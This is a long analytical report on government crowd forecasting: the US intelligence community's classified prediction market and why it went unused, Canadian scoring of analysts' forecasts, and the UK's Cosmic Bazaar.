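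The study also found a use for the reports that a market price cannot replace. Reading a report usually moved readers' estimates towards its forecast, without significantly improving their accuracy overall. But in 37 cases a reader moved away from the forecast. For example, one began at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. In 32 of these cases the new estimate was more accurate. This is a small subset, but it suggests that the readers learned something from the reports' explanations of why events might happen, even when they rejected the conclusion.

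### Where the 30% claim came from

A different claim about accuracy became much better known. Citing a participant in the project, David Ignatius wrote in a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013 that superforecasters, the best of the outside forecasters, had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst, even though the analysts had access to intercepted communications. The following April, The Washington Times (2014) repeated the figure from the radio network NPR.

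The study that people usually cite for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the classified market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. They add that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he cannot have had the finished results. They do not know what he had seen.

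*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, explains what Goldstein's team compared. The percentage is how much lower the project's Brier score was than the classified market's (0.15 versus 0.23, averaged over the days that questions were open). The winning method was All Surveys Logit, which Goldstein's team picked after the results were in. That could have made the method look better than it was, but the team reported that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

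This method drew on the project's ordinary forecasters as well as its superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm that no data exist to compare superforecasters directly with the classified market, and they admit that imprecise wording on their own company's website added to the confusion. Even the project's leaders described the result inconsistently. In a passage AI Impacts quotes, Tetlock accurately called it a win over a prediction market inside the intelligence community. But a 2017 paper by Mellers, Tetlock and others attributed the win to superforecasters and described the losers simply as US intelligence analysts.

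The comparison covered two crowds of forecasters, one inside the intelligence agencies and one outside. It did not include the agencies' reports, so it cannot show that the outside crowd was more accurate than they were. It also cannot show that classified information didn't help, because the two crowds' forecasts were combined differently. Arb found that the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the intelligence community's classified market. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the intelligence community. If the outsiders had understood world events better, they should have won with a market or a plain average too. Much of their 34.7% advantage probably came from the formula used to combine their forecasts, which nobody had tried on the analysts' forecasts.

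The gap may also have other causes. The project paid its forecasters, though only with gift cards. People tend to trust secret information more than public information of the same quality, which could have misled the analysts. The classified market's traders may also have been forecasting outside their specialties. As a commenter on Arb's review points out, the market's forecast for the rouble might have come partly from a specialist in the Horn of Africa who was taking a break from work.

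One study found the project more accurate than the market, and the other found the market more accurate than the reports. Together they are poor evidence that volunteers relying on newspapers were far more accurate than the agencies' best experts, because the studies used different questions and the second result is weak for the reasons Mandel gives.

### What a manager could fairly have believed by 2020

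When the market closed in 2020, an intelligence manager could reasonably have believed that its prices were more accurate than the probabilities readers would infer from a report. The evidence justified only moderate confidence, because it came largely from 99 questions, five readers and reports that were then at least six years old. The prices also needed some correction, because events the market priced as likely had often failed to happen.

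She had better reason to think that the market could be improved. The project's randomised experiment and Goldstein's comparison both suggested that a weighted and adjusted poll would be more accurate than a market, and polls also work better when few people answer each question. An agency could have run such a poll with its own cleared analysts. She had no good reason to think that amateurs understood foreign politics better than her staff did, or that she could do without the reports.

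She could also have settled much of the argument herself by running a trial that Mandel proposed. It would have given the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts using the approved verbal terms and others using numbers. The results would have shown whether the market's advantage came from pooling opinions or just from writing down a percentage. He thought such a trial would be easy to design and that the main obstacle was how rarely the agencies allowed one. In the meantime, the evidence was good enough to justify printing the market's price beside the analysts' wording, which would have taken little effort, but not to justify overruling the analysts whenever the two disagreed.

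## Why US intelligence analysts and officials did not use those forecasts

By 2020 the agencies had reasonable grounds to print the market's forecasts beside their analysts' wording. But they had hardly ever cited the market in their finished reports, and they let it close.

### No office would run it

IARPA had set up the market with the office that oversees analytic standards for the Director of National Intelligence. Because IARPA exists to fund research, it needed a "transition partner", an office that would run the finished tool and get its forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, took on this role and later handed it back. One official told Samotin and colleagues that IARPA's leaders then decided that running a mature system was outside their mission. Funding ran out in 2020.

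In its later years, running the market seems to have been a side job. An IARPA biography of Seth Goldstein, who helped manage it, mentions it after two research programmes and a prize competition he also ran.

One explanation in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) is that some forecasting programmes had no clear user in mind and did too little to reach one. The paper also blames what Pentagon insiders call "the valley of death" between research and routine use, where researchers stop paying for a technology before its intended users think it is mature enough to buy. The first explanation fits this market better, because the market had worked for years with thousands of participants. If analysts or officials had been asking for the prices, the council would have had a reason to keep the market, so the lack of an owner was probably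 a result of the neglect as well as a cause of it.

The agencies made no more use of the Good Judgment Project's polls than of the prediction market, even though the polls had been more accurate. They circulated the project's training module to analysts, but nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include a poll's forecast in a finished report.

### What 25 insiders blamed

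Samotin and colleagues held 25 half-hour interviews between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had typically spent 12 years in government, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to national security adviser. The researchers approached people they knew through earlier forecasting projects or academic work, some of whom suggested colleagues to interview.

The researchers began with five possible explanations, drawn from studies of bureaucracy, risk communication and how organisations adopt technology. They then asked each person how to make sure that new forecasting projects "get past the R&D stage" and become permanent. Each researcher separately judged which explanations an answer supported, and they settled disagreements by discussion. An answer could support several explanations, and supported 1.8 on average.

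| Explanation | Interviewees | Share | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is in charge of them |
| Lack of interest | 14 | 56% | Officials can't see what to do with a probability |
| Doubts about efficacy | 12 | 48% | People don't know the platforms' record |
| Ease of use | 2 | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to experiment |
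| Lack of transparency | 2 | 8% | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

The top three explanations came up far more often than the bottom two, but the differences among the top three could be due to chance. The percentages also measure causes only indirectly, because the researchers' main question was how to make the next project last, not why the previous one failed. For example, the researchers took a call for a senior sponsor as a sign that officials lacked interest, but it could equally mean that no office was responsible for the project.

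### Rank, records and job descriptions

Many of the complaints about bureaucracy concerned how duties were assigned. One interviewee said that the agencies keep analysts isolated on specific tasks, which discourages them from trying new techniques. Two others said that no agency is responsible for introducing analytic tools across the intelligence community. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," another said. Analysts could therefore ignore the market without neglecting any assigned duty.

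Some interviewees thought using the market could harm an analyst. One called it disruptive because it gave people's views equal value whatever their rank. Suppose an analyst's superior, a senior specialist, has assured the White House that a coup is unlikely, but the market price implies a 45% chance. If the analyst quotes that price, she is setting her superior's judgment against that of an anonymous crowd, which may include the superior's own junior staff. If the superior also reviews her report, she has an obvious reason to leave the number out.

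Another interviewee speculated that mid-level officials feared numerical forecasts because they "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". This may well be true of numerical forecasts in general, but it explains the neglect of this market less well, because trading was voluntary and the price was nobody's personal prediction. The risk to an analyst came from printing the price beside her own judgment, because a reader could later see which had been closer. A third interviewee said that analysts dread being second-guessed, and that the agencies look for other sources only after a disaster on the scale of 9/11.

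These accounts are plausible, but most describe what the speaker thought other people feared. People rarely tell an interviewer that they ignored a useful tool to protect their own standing.

### "Interesting, but not immediately relevant"

The interviewees who blamed lack of interest mostly meant that decision-makers had little use for the numbers. One thought that the platforms' supporters had concentrated on questions with measurable answers, which made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another found the forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant", and predicted that they would remain among the things policymakers mean to read but rarely do.

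The programmes' own priorities contributed to the forecasts going unused. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a new platform, points out that IARPA designed its tournaments to find out how accurate crowds could be, so the organisers chose questions that were easy to write and settle over questions that were more relevant to policy.

But most policymakers probably never saw the market's prices, because so few reports cited them. Analysts who left the prices out because they thought policymakers wouldn't care were guessing how their readers would react. The sample did include some senior officials who could speak for themselves, which makes the complaint that policymakers weren't interested more credible. Still, the interviews are better evidence that analysts expected indifference than that officials had considered the forecasts and rejected them.

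Doubts about whether the market worked were reasonable in its early years, when it was a new platform on which colleagues bet points and analysts had no published record to consult. The main published comparison of the market with intelligence reports came out in 2018, two years before the market closed. One interviewee thought that the agencies had started too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* (2015) made such methods widely known. Another, a former analyst, said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all", and had assumed the traders were bored colleagues without a real job.

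Better evidence might not have been enough, however. One interviewee argued that a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's decision would encourage analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy. This makes sense if analysts care mainly about influence, but the market could not produce such stories until somebody used it.

### Did people want reasons as well as numbers?

Only two people gave answers that the researchers classed as concerns about transparency. One said that anyone who doesn't understand the method will tend to discount the result. That count probably understates the concern, because when the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted an explanation of the method. Some also wanted to know who had taken part, how accurate earlier forecasts had been, or what evidence lay behind the number. One interviewee said that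 readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, which neither the market nor the Good Judgment Project's programme had systematically summarised.

A market price is hard to dispute or build on because it comes without reasons. An analyst who reads that a colleague expects a ceasefire to collapse because one side is moving artillery can check the claim and put it in her own report. If she sees only that the market has moved from 30% to 45%, she has to work out the reason herself. The same interviewee also thought that analysts would have used the prices more if they had been easier to cite under the rules for documenting the basis of a judgment. None of the researchers' five explanations quite covered this obstacle, which would have been one of the easiest to remove.

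Ease of use may also matter more than its 8% suggests. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that opinions about using and interpreting the platforms might have been stronger if more people had tried them.

### What secrecy did

Only government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could trade on the market's classified network. This kept out academics, most allied officials and the many civil servants who lack that clearance. The classified network also made the forecasts harder to circulate, because no one could simply email them to an official who worked mainly on unclassified systems. One interviewee wanted a phone app for making and reading forecasts, but conceded that it would work only for an unclassified platform.

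There were good reasons for the restrictions. Cleared staff can answer questions whose wording would reveal secrets, and a closed network makes it harder for a hostile government to manipulate the market price. One interviewee also worried that an open platform would cause leaks, and the suspected insider bets of 2026 have since made that danger more concrete.

Samotin and colleagues asked whether future platforms should be open or closed, and 18 people gave an opinion:

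| Preferred platform | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified only | 9 | 50% |
| One of each | 6 | 33% |
| Classified only | 3 | 17% |

One supporter of an open platform thought the classified market could be too short-sighted. All the interviewees wanted to invite allies, whose different assumptions might expose American blind spots. One pointed out that this would probably require an unclassified system.

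Ciocca and colleagues appear to draw on the same interviews, since one distinctive quotation is in both papers. One of their interviewees expected supposed experts, who are poor at spotting sudden breaks with the past, to dominate a classified platform. This person also said there had been "a fair amount of gaming" on the classified market, and wanted both a classified platform and an open one. Ciocca and colleagues recommend this compromise too, but in the count by Samotin and colleagues, three times as many people wanted only an open platform as wanted only a closed one.

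Secrecy may also have affected what analysts thought their job was. Josh Kerbel, then the chief analytic methodologist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued this in *The U.S. Intelligence Community Wants Disruptive Change* (2016), while the market was still running. He wrote that classified collection encourages narrow specialisms and hierarchy, because people may see only what they need to know and somebody has to control who sees what. He also wrote that it leads analysts to assume their work is valuable because it contains secrets. In one case he describes, a large group of analysts and managers heard about a defence official who wanted more thinking from them and less collection. A senior analyst replied that the official was not an intelligence officer and didn't know what good intelligence was, and the group laughed in agreement.

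Kerbel was writing about new methods in general and did not mention the market. One meeting is also only an anecdote. But if analysts do value their work for the secrets in it, they will see little point in a percentage with no secret source.

Secrecy still can't be the main reason analysts ignored the market in their reports. Those who wrote finished reports worked with classified material every day and could have looked up the price. The agencies also left out the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, which did not rely on secrets. Secrecy mattered more outside the agencies. Few academics, journalists or members of Congress could compare a report with the market's price that week, so the agencies faced little outside pressure to explain why they had ignored the market.

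### A sponsor, a rule or the president's briefing

Most of the people who blamed lack of interest thought a senior "champion" could solve it without changing how every policymaker reads intelligence. One suggested an under secretary for intelligence, adding that "someone who controls money is always good". Another imagined a senior official asking to see "the crowdsource box" in each report, so that analysts would have to supply one.

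A related idea was to put crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary that the agencies prepare for the president. Offices compete to get their work into it, so one interviewee expected other offices to start using the forecasts in the hope of similar attention. Ciocca and colleagues propose including the forecasts in ordinary briefings as extra evidence, particularly where analysts disagree with them. They also propose letting policymakers submit questions, which is a better answer to the complaint about relevance because the official who asked a question would be interested in the forecast.

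Relying on a champion is risky because senior officials leave. A successor can drop the crowdsource box as easily as the champion introduced it, and the analysts will know that. A written rule might last longer. Sixty percent of the interviewees said analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. One thought this was the only way to get people to invest in the tool. Another said it would stop people from cherry-picking evidence as a report went up the chain of command.

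Samotin and colleagues think such a rule would fit the existing standards for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which already call for analysts to consider alternative explanations and use structured methods to reduce bias. Since 2015 the standards have also assigned ranges of probability to terms such as "likely". Ciocca and colleagues complain that the ranges are too wide, since "likely" covers 55% to 80%. The directive is a useful precedent for a rule about probabilities, but its wide ranges suggest that such a rule could also be loose.

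Three interviewees opposed requiring analysts to cite the forecasts. They expected analysts to comply only as a formality, to stop taking the forecasts seriously, or to resist in ways that would damage the platform in the long run. This is a serious objection, because an analyst can satisfy the rule with a stock sentence saying that the market relies on incomplete information, and the forecasts might still not be used in decisions.

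Ciocca and colleagues prefer a milder rule, under which analysts could choose whether to use the forecasts but would have to explain any disagreement with them. An analyst could easily avoid explaining by never looking at the forecast, so the rule would work only if somebody else, such as an editor, put the forecast into the draft. The analyst would then have to explain only large gaps between the forecast and their own judgment, which would limit the paperwork.

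Any of these remedies needs an office to carry it out. Ten interviewees suggested the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight suggested the National Intelligence Council, which is part of it. Nobody suggested the Defense Department, and three people said it would be a poor choice. Samotin and colleagues favour the director's office because the council had already given up the market once. They would like the director's office to have a unit whose mission is to introduce analytic tools across the agencies.

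### How far to trust the interviews

Samotin and colleagues warn that their interviewees probably don't represent intelligence professionals in general. People with ties to forecasting projects are likely to think better of them than the typical analyst does. The researchers say it is unclear how this would affect explanations for why the forecasts were neglected. Supporters of a failed project may be more willing to blame other people's incentives than to question the project's usefulness. Horowitz also directed Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania that had publicly recommended a new platform, so some interviewees may have been polite about the idea.

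The two papers also describe the interviewees' experience differently. Samotin and colleagues say that all of them had first-hand experience or knowledge of the platforms, while Ciocca and colleagues say that some had no experience with geopolitical forecasting. This matters because someone who never used the market can report its reputation but not what it was like to use.

The study's larger limit is that it collected opinions about causes and did not test them. An agency could have measured the effect of incentives by requiring the crowdsource box in some offices' reports, leaving it optional in others, and comparing how often policymakers asked about the forecasts or changed a plan. No agency tried this. The interviews do show that well-placed people saw several obstacles at once, so removing only one might have changed little.

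### The platforms that followed

On 27 September 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced a new crowd forecasting tool at a Perry World House conference. Muir said it would be "inclusive, open, and responsive" to analysts' and policymakers' wishes for transparency and relevance (quoted in Moore, Rosen and Ruhl, 2021, *How to See the Future*). The National Intelligence Council had also created a forecasting position, and the CIA was planning a workshop on thinking in probabilities.

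A public platform called INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risks) opened in February 2022. It grew out of Foretell, a forecasting site at Georgetown University, and began with questions on artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change. Two more platforms, for staff in civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community, were due later that year.

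Ciocca and colleagues list INFER as a National Intelligence Council programme, and the council had announced the effort. But according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, as INFER was later called, a University of Maryland laboratory and a company called Cultivate Labs ran the first platform, with seed money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Classified sites were a goal for the future. Relying on outsiders and private money made INFER easier to start, but it left no government office with an obvious duty to use the results.

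On average, the interviewees gave a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The five-year mark is only now arriving, and the forecast will be hard to score because "adopted" could mean anything from opening a website to changing the president's briefing.

INFER said in its review *Looking back* (2023) that its forecasts had given government stakeholders a diverse, outside perspective. In February 2024 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, partnered with Cultivate Labs to rebrand the platform, and relaunched the programme that September, according to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). In May 2025, RAND (2025) still described its aim as becoming the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions.

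The programme has since closed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's read-only archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons. The public programme attracted fewer people than the classified market's 4,300, which suggests that secrecy was not the main limit on the size of the crowd. Its forecasters also wrote 183,752 rationales, more than nine for every ten forecasts, so readers who wanted reasons could find plenty.

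Open access and written reasons were therefore not enough to keep the programme going. It may have closed for an unrelated reason, such as the end of a grant, so its closure is only weak evidence about which obstacle mattered most. But the archive describes the crowd's estimates as informing RAND's own research and policy analysis, which is very different from the finished reports and briefings that Muir's audience had in mind.

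In a proposal written for the administration that took office in January 2025, the Federation of American Scientists asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to resume crowd forecasting. An outside research centre would run a pilot, and staff from bodies such as the National Security Council and the Defense Department would help write the questions. One of the two organisations the Federation suggested for the pilot was the RAND programme that has now closed. The Federation also called for a review of how forecasts had influenced decisions, which would have supplied the evidence of use that earlier programmes lacked.

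In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to shrink her office by more than 40% and to close the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which one of the 25 interviewees had recommended as a home for crowd forecasts. A smaller office will find it harder to spare staff for crowd forecasting, which no law requires it to do.

More recent advice from RAND is less ambitious. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) suggest adding forecasting to methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and exercises in which a "red team" argues the other side. An analyst could do this without finding an official owner for a new platform or quoting a crowd against her superiors. It might not reduce accuracy much either, since Mandel found that individual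 analysts who wrote down their own probabilities did about as well as the market. But the number in the report would then be the analyst's own, and she would be responsible if it turned out to be wrong.

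## Fear of being scored, and a Canadian unit that scored itself

Some of the US interviewees thought officials avoided numerical forecasts because these would leave a record of their errors. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that this fear is a rational response to the way politicians judge the agencies. As leaders of the Good Judgment Project, they had an interest in persuading agencies to score their forecasts. But a small Canadian unit had already done so, and its analysts scored well.

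### Blamed for a miss, then for a false alarm

Tetlock and Mellers's main example is a pair of failures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics said that intelligence agencies had failed to connect the dots. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the weapons of mass destruction the agencies had described turned out not to exist, critics said they had connected too many. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that has just missed an attack warns more readily, so it raises more false alarms. It then gets a reputation for crying wolf, becomes more reluctant to warn, and is more likely to miss the next attack.

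An agency that warns more readily catches more coups but also raises more false alarms, without getting better at telling which countries are about to have one. Suppose 100 countries are about to have a coup and 100 are not. An agency that warns readily might flag 90 of the first group and 50 of the second. With the same evidence and skill, a more reluctant agency might flag 50 of the first and 10 of the second. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. To catch more coups with fewer false alarms, an agency needs better information or better judgment, and it can learn what improves its judgment only by scoring its forecasts.

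Two failures are weak evidence for a cycle. The agencies may have been wrong about Iraq for reasons unrelated to 9/11, such as political pressure. Tetlock and Mellers also admit that their estimate of how much the blame game reduces accuracy is "purely speculative". They have better evidence about hindsight, since experiments show that people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. An analyst who gave an attack a reasonable 10% chance may therefore look careless after it happens.

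An agency can protect itself by writing forecasts that nobody can prove wrong. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical one, in which North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats but a new leader raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" in either direction. An analyst who wrote this could claim to be right whether North Korea attacked Seoul, reformed its economy or changed nothing.

### How blame changes the threshold for warning

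Blame can also give an official a different decision threshold from the country's. Suppose she loses F units of reputation for a false alarm, M units for a miss, and nothing when she is right. If the probability of an attack is p, her expected blame is (1 − p) × F if she warns and p × M if she keeps quiet. Warning is the safer choice for her when

p > F/(F + M)

Suppose a false alarm brings her 9 units of blame because she alone gave the warning, while a miss brings only 1 because all her colleagues missed the attack too. She will warn only if the probability of an attack is above 90%. At 40%, her expected blame is 5.4 if she warns and 0.4 if she stays silent. But if a precaution costing 10 would prevent a loss of 200, as in the earlier example, the country benefits from acting at any probability above 5%. Her silence at 40% leaves it with an expected loss of 80 that it could have avoided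 for 10.

If the penalties are reversed, her threshold falls to 10%. She will warn too often about threats that call for an expensive response, such as an evacuation that is worthwhile only above 30%. She will still warn slightly too rarely where the country's threshold is 5%.

| Blame for a false alarm | Blame for a miss | She warns above | If the country's threshold is 5% | If the country's threshold is 30% |
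|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | Warns far too rarely | Warns far too rarely |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Warns too rarely | Warns too rarely |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | Warns slightly too rarely | Warns too often |
| 1 | 19 | 5% | Matches the country | Warns too often |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | Warns too often | Warns far too often |

No single pattern of blame suits every threat, because the costs of acting and of failing to act vary from one threat to another.

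A crowd forecast can change these penalties. If a 40% forecast was in the files before the attack, the official can no longer say that nobody saw it coming. Suppose this raises the blame for a miss from 1 unit to 9, while the blame for a false alarm stays at 9. Her threshold for warning then drops from 90% to 50%. She is more willing to warn, but at 40% she would still keep quiet, and she now has a reason to wish that nobody had recorded the forecast. Real officials also care about the country, and a correct warning can earn them credit. The formula therefore shows how blame could lead them to ignore a forecast, but not how often it does.

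### Judging the method or the result

Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to judge analysts partly on their accuracy. In a companion chapter, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), they distinguish process accountability (judging how people did their work) from outcome accountability (judging whether they were right). US agencies rely mostly on process. Of the eight standards in the 2007 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, seven covered practices such as describing sources and arguing logically. Only the last was about making accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish.

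Process accountability rewards analysts for writing reports that a reviewer cannot fault. This protects analysts who reasoned well but were unlucky. But it also encourages them to put effort into looking rigorous, and an analyst who follows every procedure can forecast badly for years without anyone noticing.

Outcome accountability rewards an analyst for being right, whatever method she used. It lets a lone dissenter prove her worth, and it would make crowd forecasts more attractive, since an analyst could improve her score by borrowing from a more accurate source. However, it punishes bad luck if managers score only a few forecasts, and people can game it. Tetlock and Mellers cite division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying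 for services in advance, at a cost to the company. An analyst could raise her score by adding easy questions, or by insisting that a failed forecast was only early.

Many people in US intelligence would rather have critical reviews of their work than measurements of its accuracy, according to *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman. One analyst, quoted by the research organisation MITRE, objected that a warning can lead the government to prevent the event, which makes a good forecast look wrong, and that nobody usually knows whether a report influenced a decision. But an agency could leave events that its government tried to prevent out of its scoring, whatever prompted the attempt. Another analyst said, "Forecasting is a fool's errand," but the Canadian results are good evidence against that.

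### The division that kept score

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes strategic assessments for Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and for other senior officials. Alan Barnes directed its Middle East and Africa Division from 1995 to 2011. He gave his analysts a fixed list of terms with numerical equivalents, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The analysts put the numbers in internal versions of their reports, and Barnes began comparing the forecasts with what happened.

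David Mandel, who later criticised the study of the US classified market, describes his collaboration with Barnes in *Policy Options* (2014). He writes that seeing the numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean. When he heard about Barnes's checks, he realised they could support a proper study and offered to do the statistics.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined the work of 15 analysts from March 2005 to December 2011. They could score fewer than half of the judgments in the reports:

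| Judgments remaining | Number | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 | |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 | The rest were explanations or conditional forecasts |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 | Words such as "could" were too vague to convert |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 | Some events were poorly defined |
| Forecasts in the main analysis | 1,514 | Teams had made some, and others had incomplete records |

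Two specialists from outside the division judged the outcomes. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them checked.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always forecast the overall rate at which the events happened. They were very good at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

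Calibration was also good, although stated probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by 12.7 percentage points. Most of this error was underconfidence, with probabilities too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes reduced the gap to 4.6 points by moving each forecast to a more extreme step on the division's own scale, for example from 75% to 90% or from 25% to 10%. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

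Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in that it does not lead officials to treat a doubtful claim as settled, but it can still lead to bad decisions. An official who takes precautions against any risk above 5% would act on a 10% forecast. The correction formula turns 10% into about 0.8%, which suggests that many such precautions would have been unnecessary. An official who needed to be 80% sure before acting might have failed to act on a 75% forecast that should have been above 90%.

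The analysts were more underconfident about hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this was because the analysts had to defend their work to managers and other sceptical readers. That fits the argument about blame, but difficulty and importance together explained only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. The analysts also made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, although forecasts in that range would have been the easiest way to avoid blame.

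### Easy questions, or good analysts?

A good score may just mean that the questions were easy. One of the division's forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, which is usually a safe prediction. The Canadians and the US classified market answered different questions, so their scores of 0.074 and 0.188 are not fairly comparable.

In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes tested this explanation and found no support for it. For example, forecasts presented as key judgments were as good as forecasts in general. This is reassuring, although a key judgment can also be easy to make. In *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2014), Mandel, Barnes and Richards found the same accuracy and underconfidence in 1,422 forecasts, some of them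 from interdepartmental committee reports.

The vague forecasts are a bigger worry. The follow-up began with 3,622 forecasts, but Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of them. If analysts wrote "could" or "might" when they were least sure, the scores left out their hardest calls. In the 2014 study, Mandel and Barnes tested this by treating every vague forecast as 50%, and the average Brier score rose only to 0.097. So vagueness probably did not create the good result, but analysts could avoid being scored by choosing a vague word, even in a division with a numerical scale.

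Scoring proved feasible for a division of 15 analysts, and it supported their reputation. Tetlock and Mellers had warned that the first agency to publish its record might lose credibility by revealing its mistakes, but these analysts were more accurate than their own cautious probabilities implied. However, a division that volunteers to be scored may have good reason to expect a flattering result. Barnes has since argued that Canadian intelligence kept the country out of the Iraq war, and if his division was confident that it had been right about Iraq, it had less to fear from being scored than its US counterparts did. Neither account of the project mentions pay or promotion depending on the scores, so the project provides little evidence of how analysts would behave under those incentives.

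The study also did not test a crowd. One analyst drafted each forecast and a manager reviewed it, often after the analyst had consulted colleagues and other officials. The consultation and review may have provided some of the benefit of several opinions, but nobody combined independent probabilities.

### Why the numbers stayed inside

The division removed the numbers before it sent out its reports, so senior officials read "very unlikely" instead of 10%. The project therefore cannot show whether they would have welcomed a percentage or acted differently because of one.

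The analysts themselves were reluctant to use numbers. According to Barnes's account, summarised in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018), they thought it was hard to calculate a probability when the uncertainty came from gaps in their knowledge, and they worried that a number would mislead readers. These objections to the method may have been sincere, but analysts who feared being scored would also have had reason to raise them.

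The scored forecasts end in December 2011, and Barnes stopped running the division the same year. This may mean that the practice depended on him, or only that the researchers had enough data. Mandel continued to study the accuracy of Canadian forecasts for several years, but Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations still do not track their accuracy. One practical reason is that finding out what happened after hundreds of forecasts takes a lot of work.

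An earlier American trial did not lead to lasting use of numbers either. The US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with numerical probabilities in 1976, according to a history published by the CIA, but by January 2015 it was telling analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products" (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* also prescribes words instead of percentages, so that readers will not think a judgment is more precise than it is. Tetlock and Mellers reply that vague words are worse, because a reader cannot tell whether "quite possible" means 10% or 70%.

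The British guidance partly meets that complaint by giving each term an approximate numerical range. British agencies could use these ranges to score their forecasts without stating percentages in their reports. In their follow-up, the Canadian researchers scored forecasts by converting the analysts' words into numbers afterwards. An agency that distrusts percentages could therefore still measure its accuracy privately, then compare its analysts with a crowd on the same questions before deciding whose forecasts to send to policymakers.

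## Government forecasts with an official owner: Cosmic Bazaar and the US COVID-19 ensemble

The US classified market closed in 2020 after no office would take it on. Two forecasting projects with official backing began in April of that year. The British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site for its own staff. In the United States, a university laboratory began combining dozens of COVID-19 models into one weekly forecast, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, put on its website. If the US market's only problem was the lack of an owner, officials should have used these forecasts much more than they used the market's.

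### Who ran Cosmic Bazaar and who took part

Cosmic Bazaar was run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a team that develops standards and training for analysts across government. The government set up PHIA in response to Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. According to Powerbase's *Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis*, PHIA is part of the Cabinet Office's Joint Intelligence Organisation, as are the staff who draft assessments for ministers. PHIA was therefore close to the people most likely to want Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts.

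Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies took part, along with people from several allied countries. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments in the first year. They answered 30 to 40 questions at a time, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date or how far Arctic sea ice would retreat. The site used prediction polls, which had done better than prediction markets in the American tournaments.

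Cosmic Bazaar was also unclassified. Forecasters could use only public information, but unlike users of the US market, they could log in from home or abroad. They forecast anonymously, so a junior data scientist could dispute an ambassador's prediction without either knowing the other's rank. They could also vote for each other's comments and attend seminars by experts. The site ranked them by accuracy, and the prizes were virtual badges and branded notebooks.

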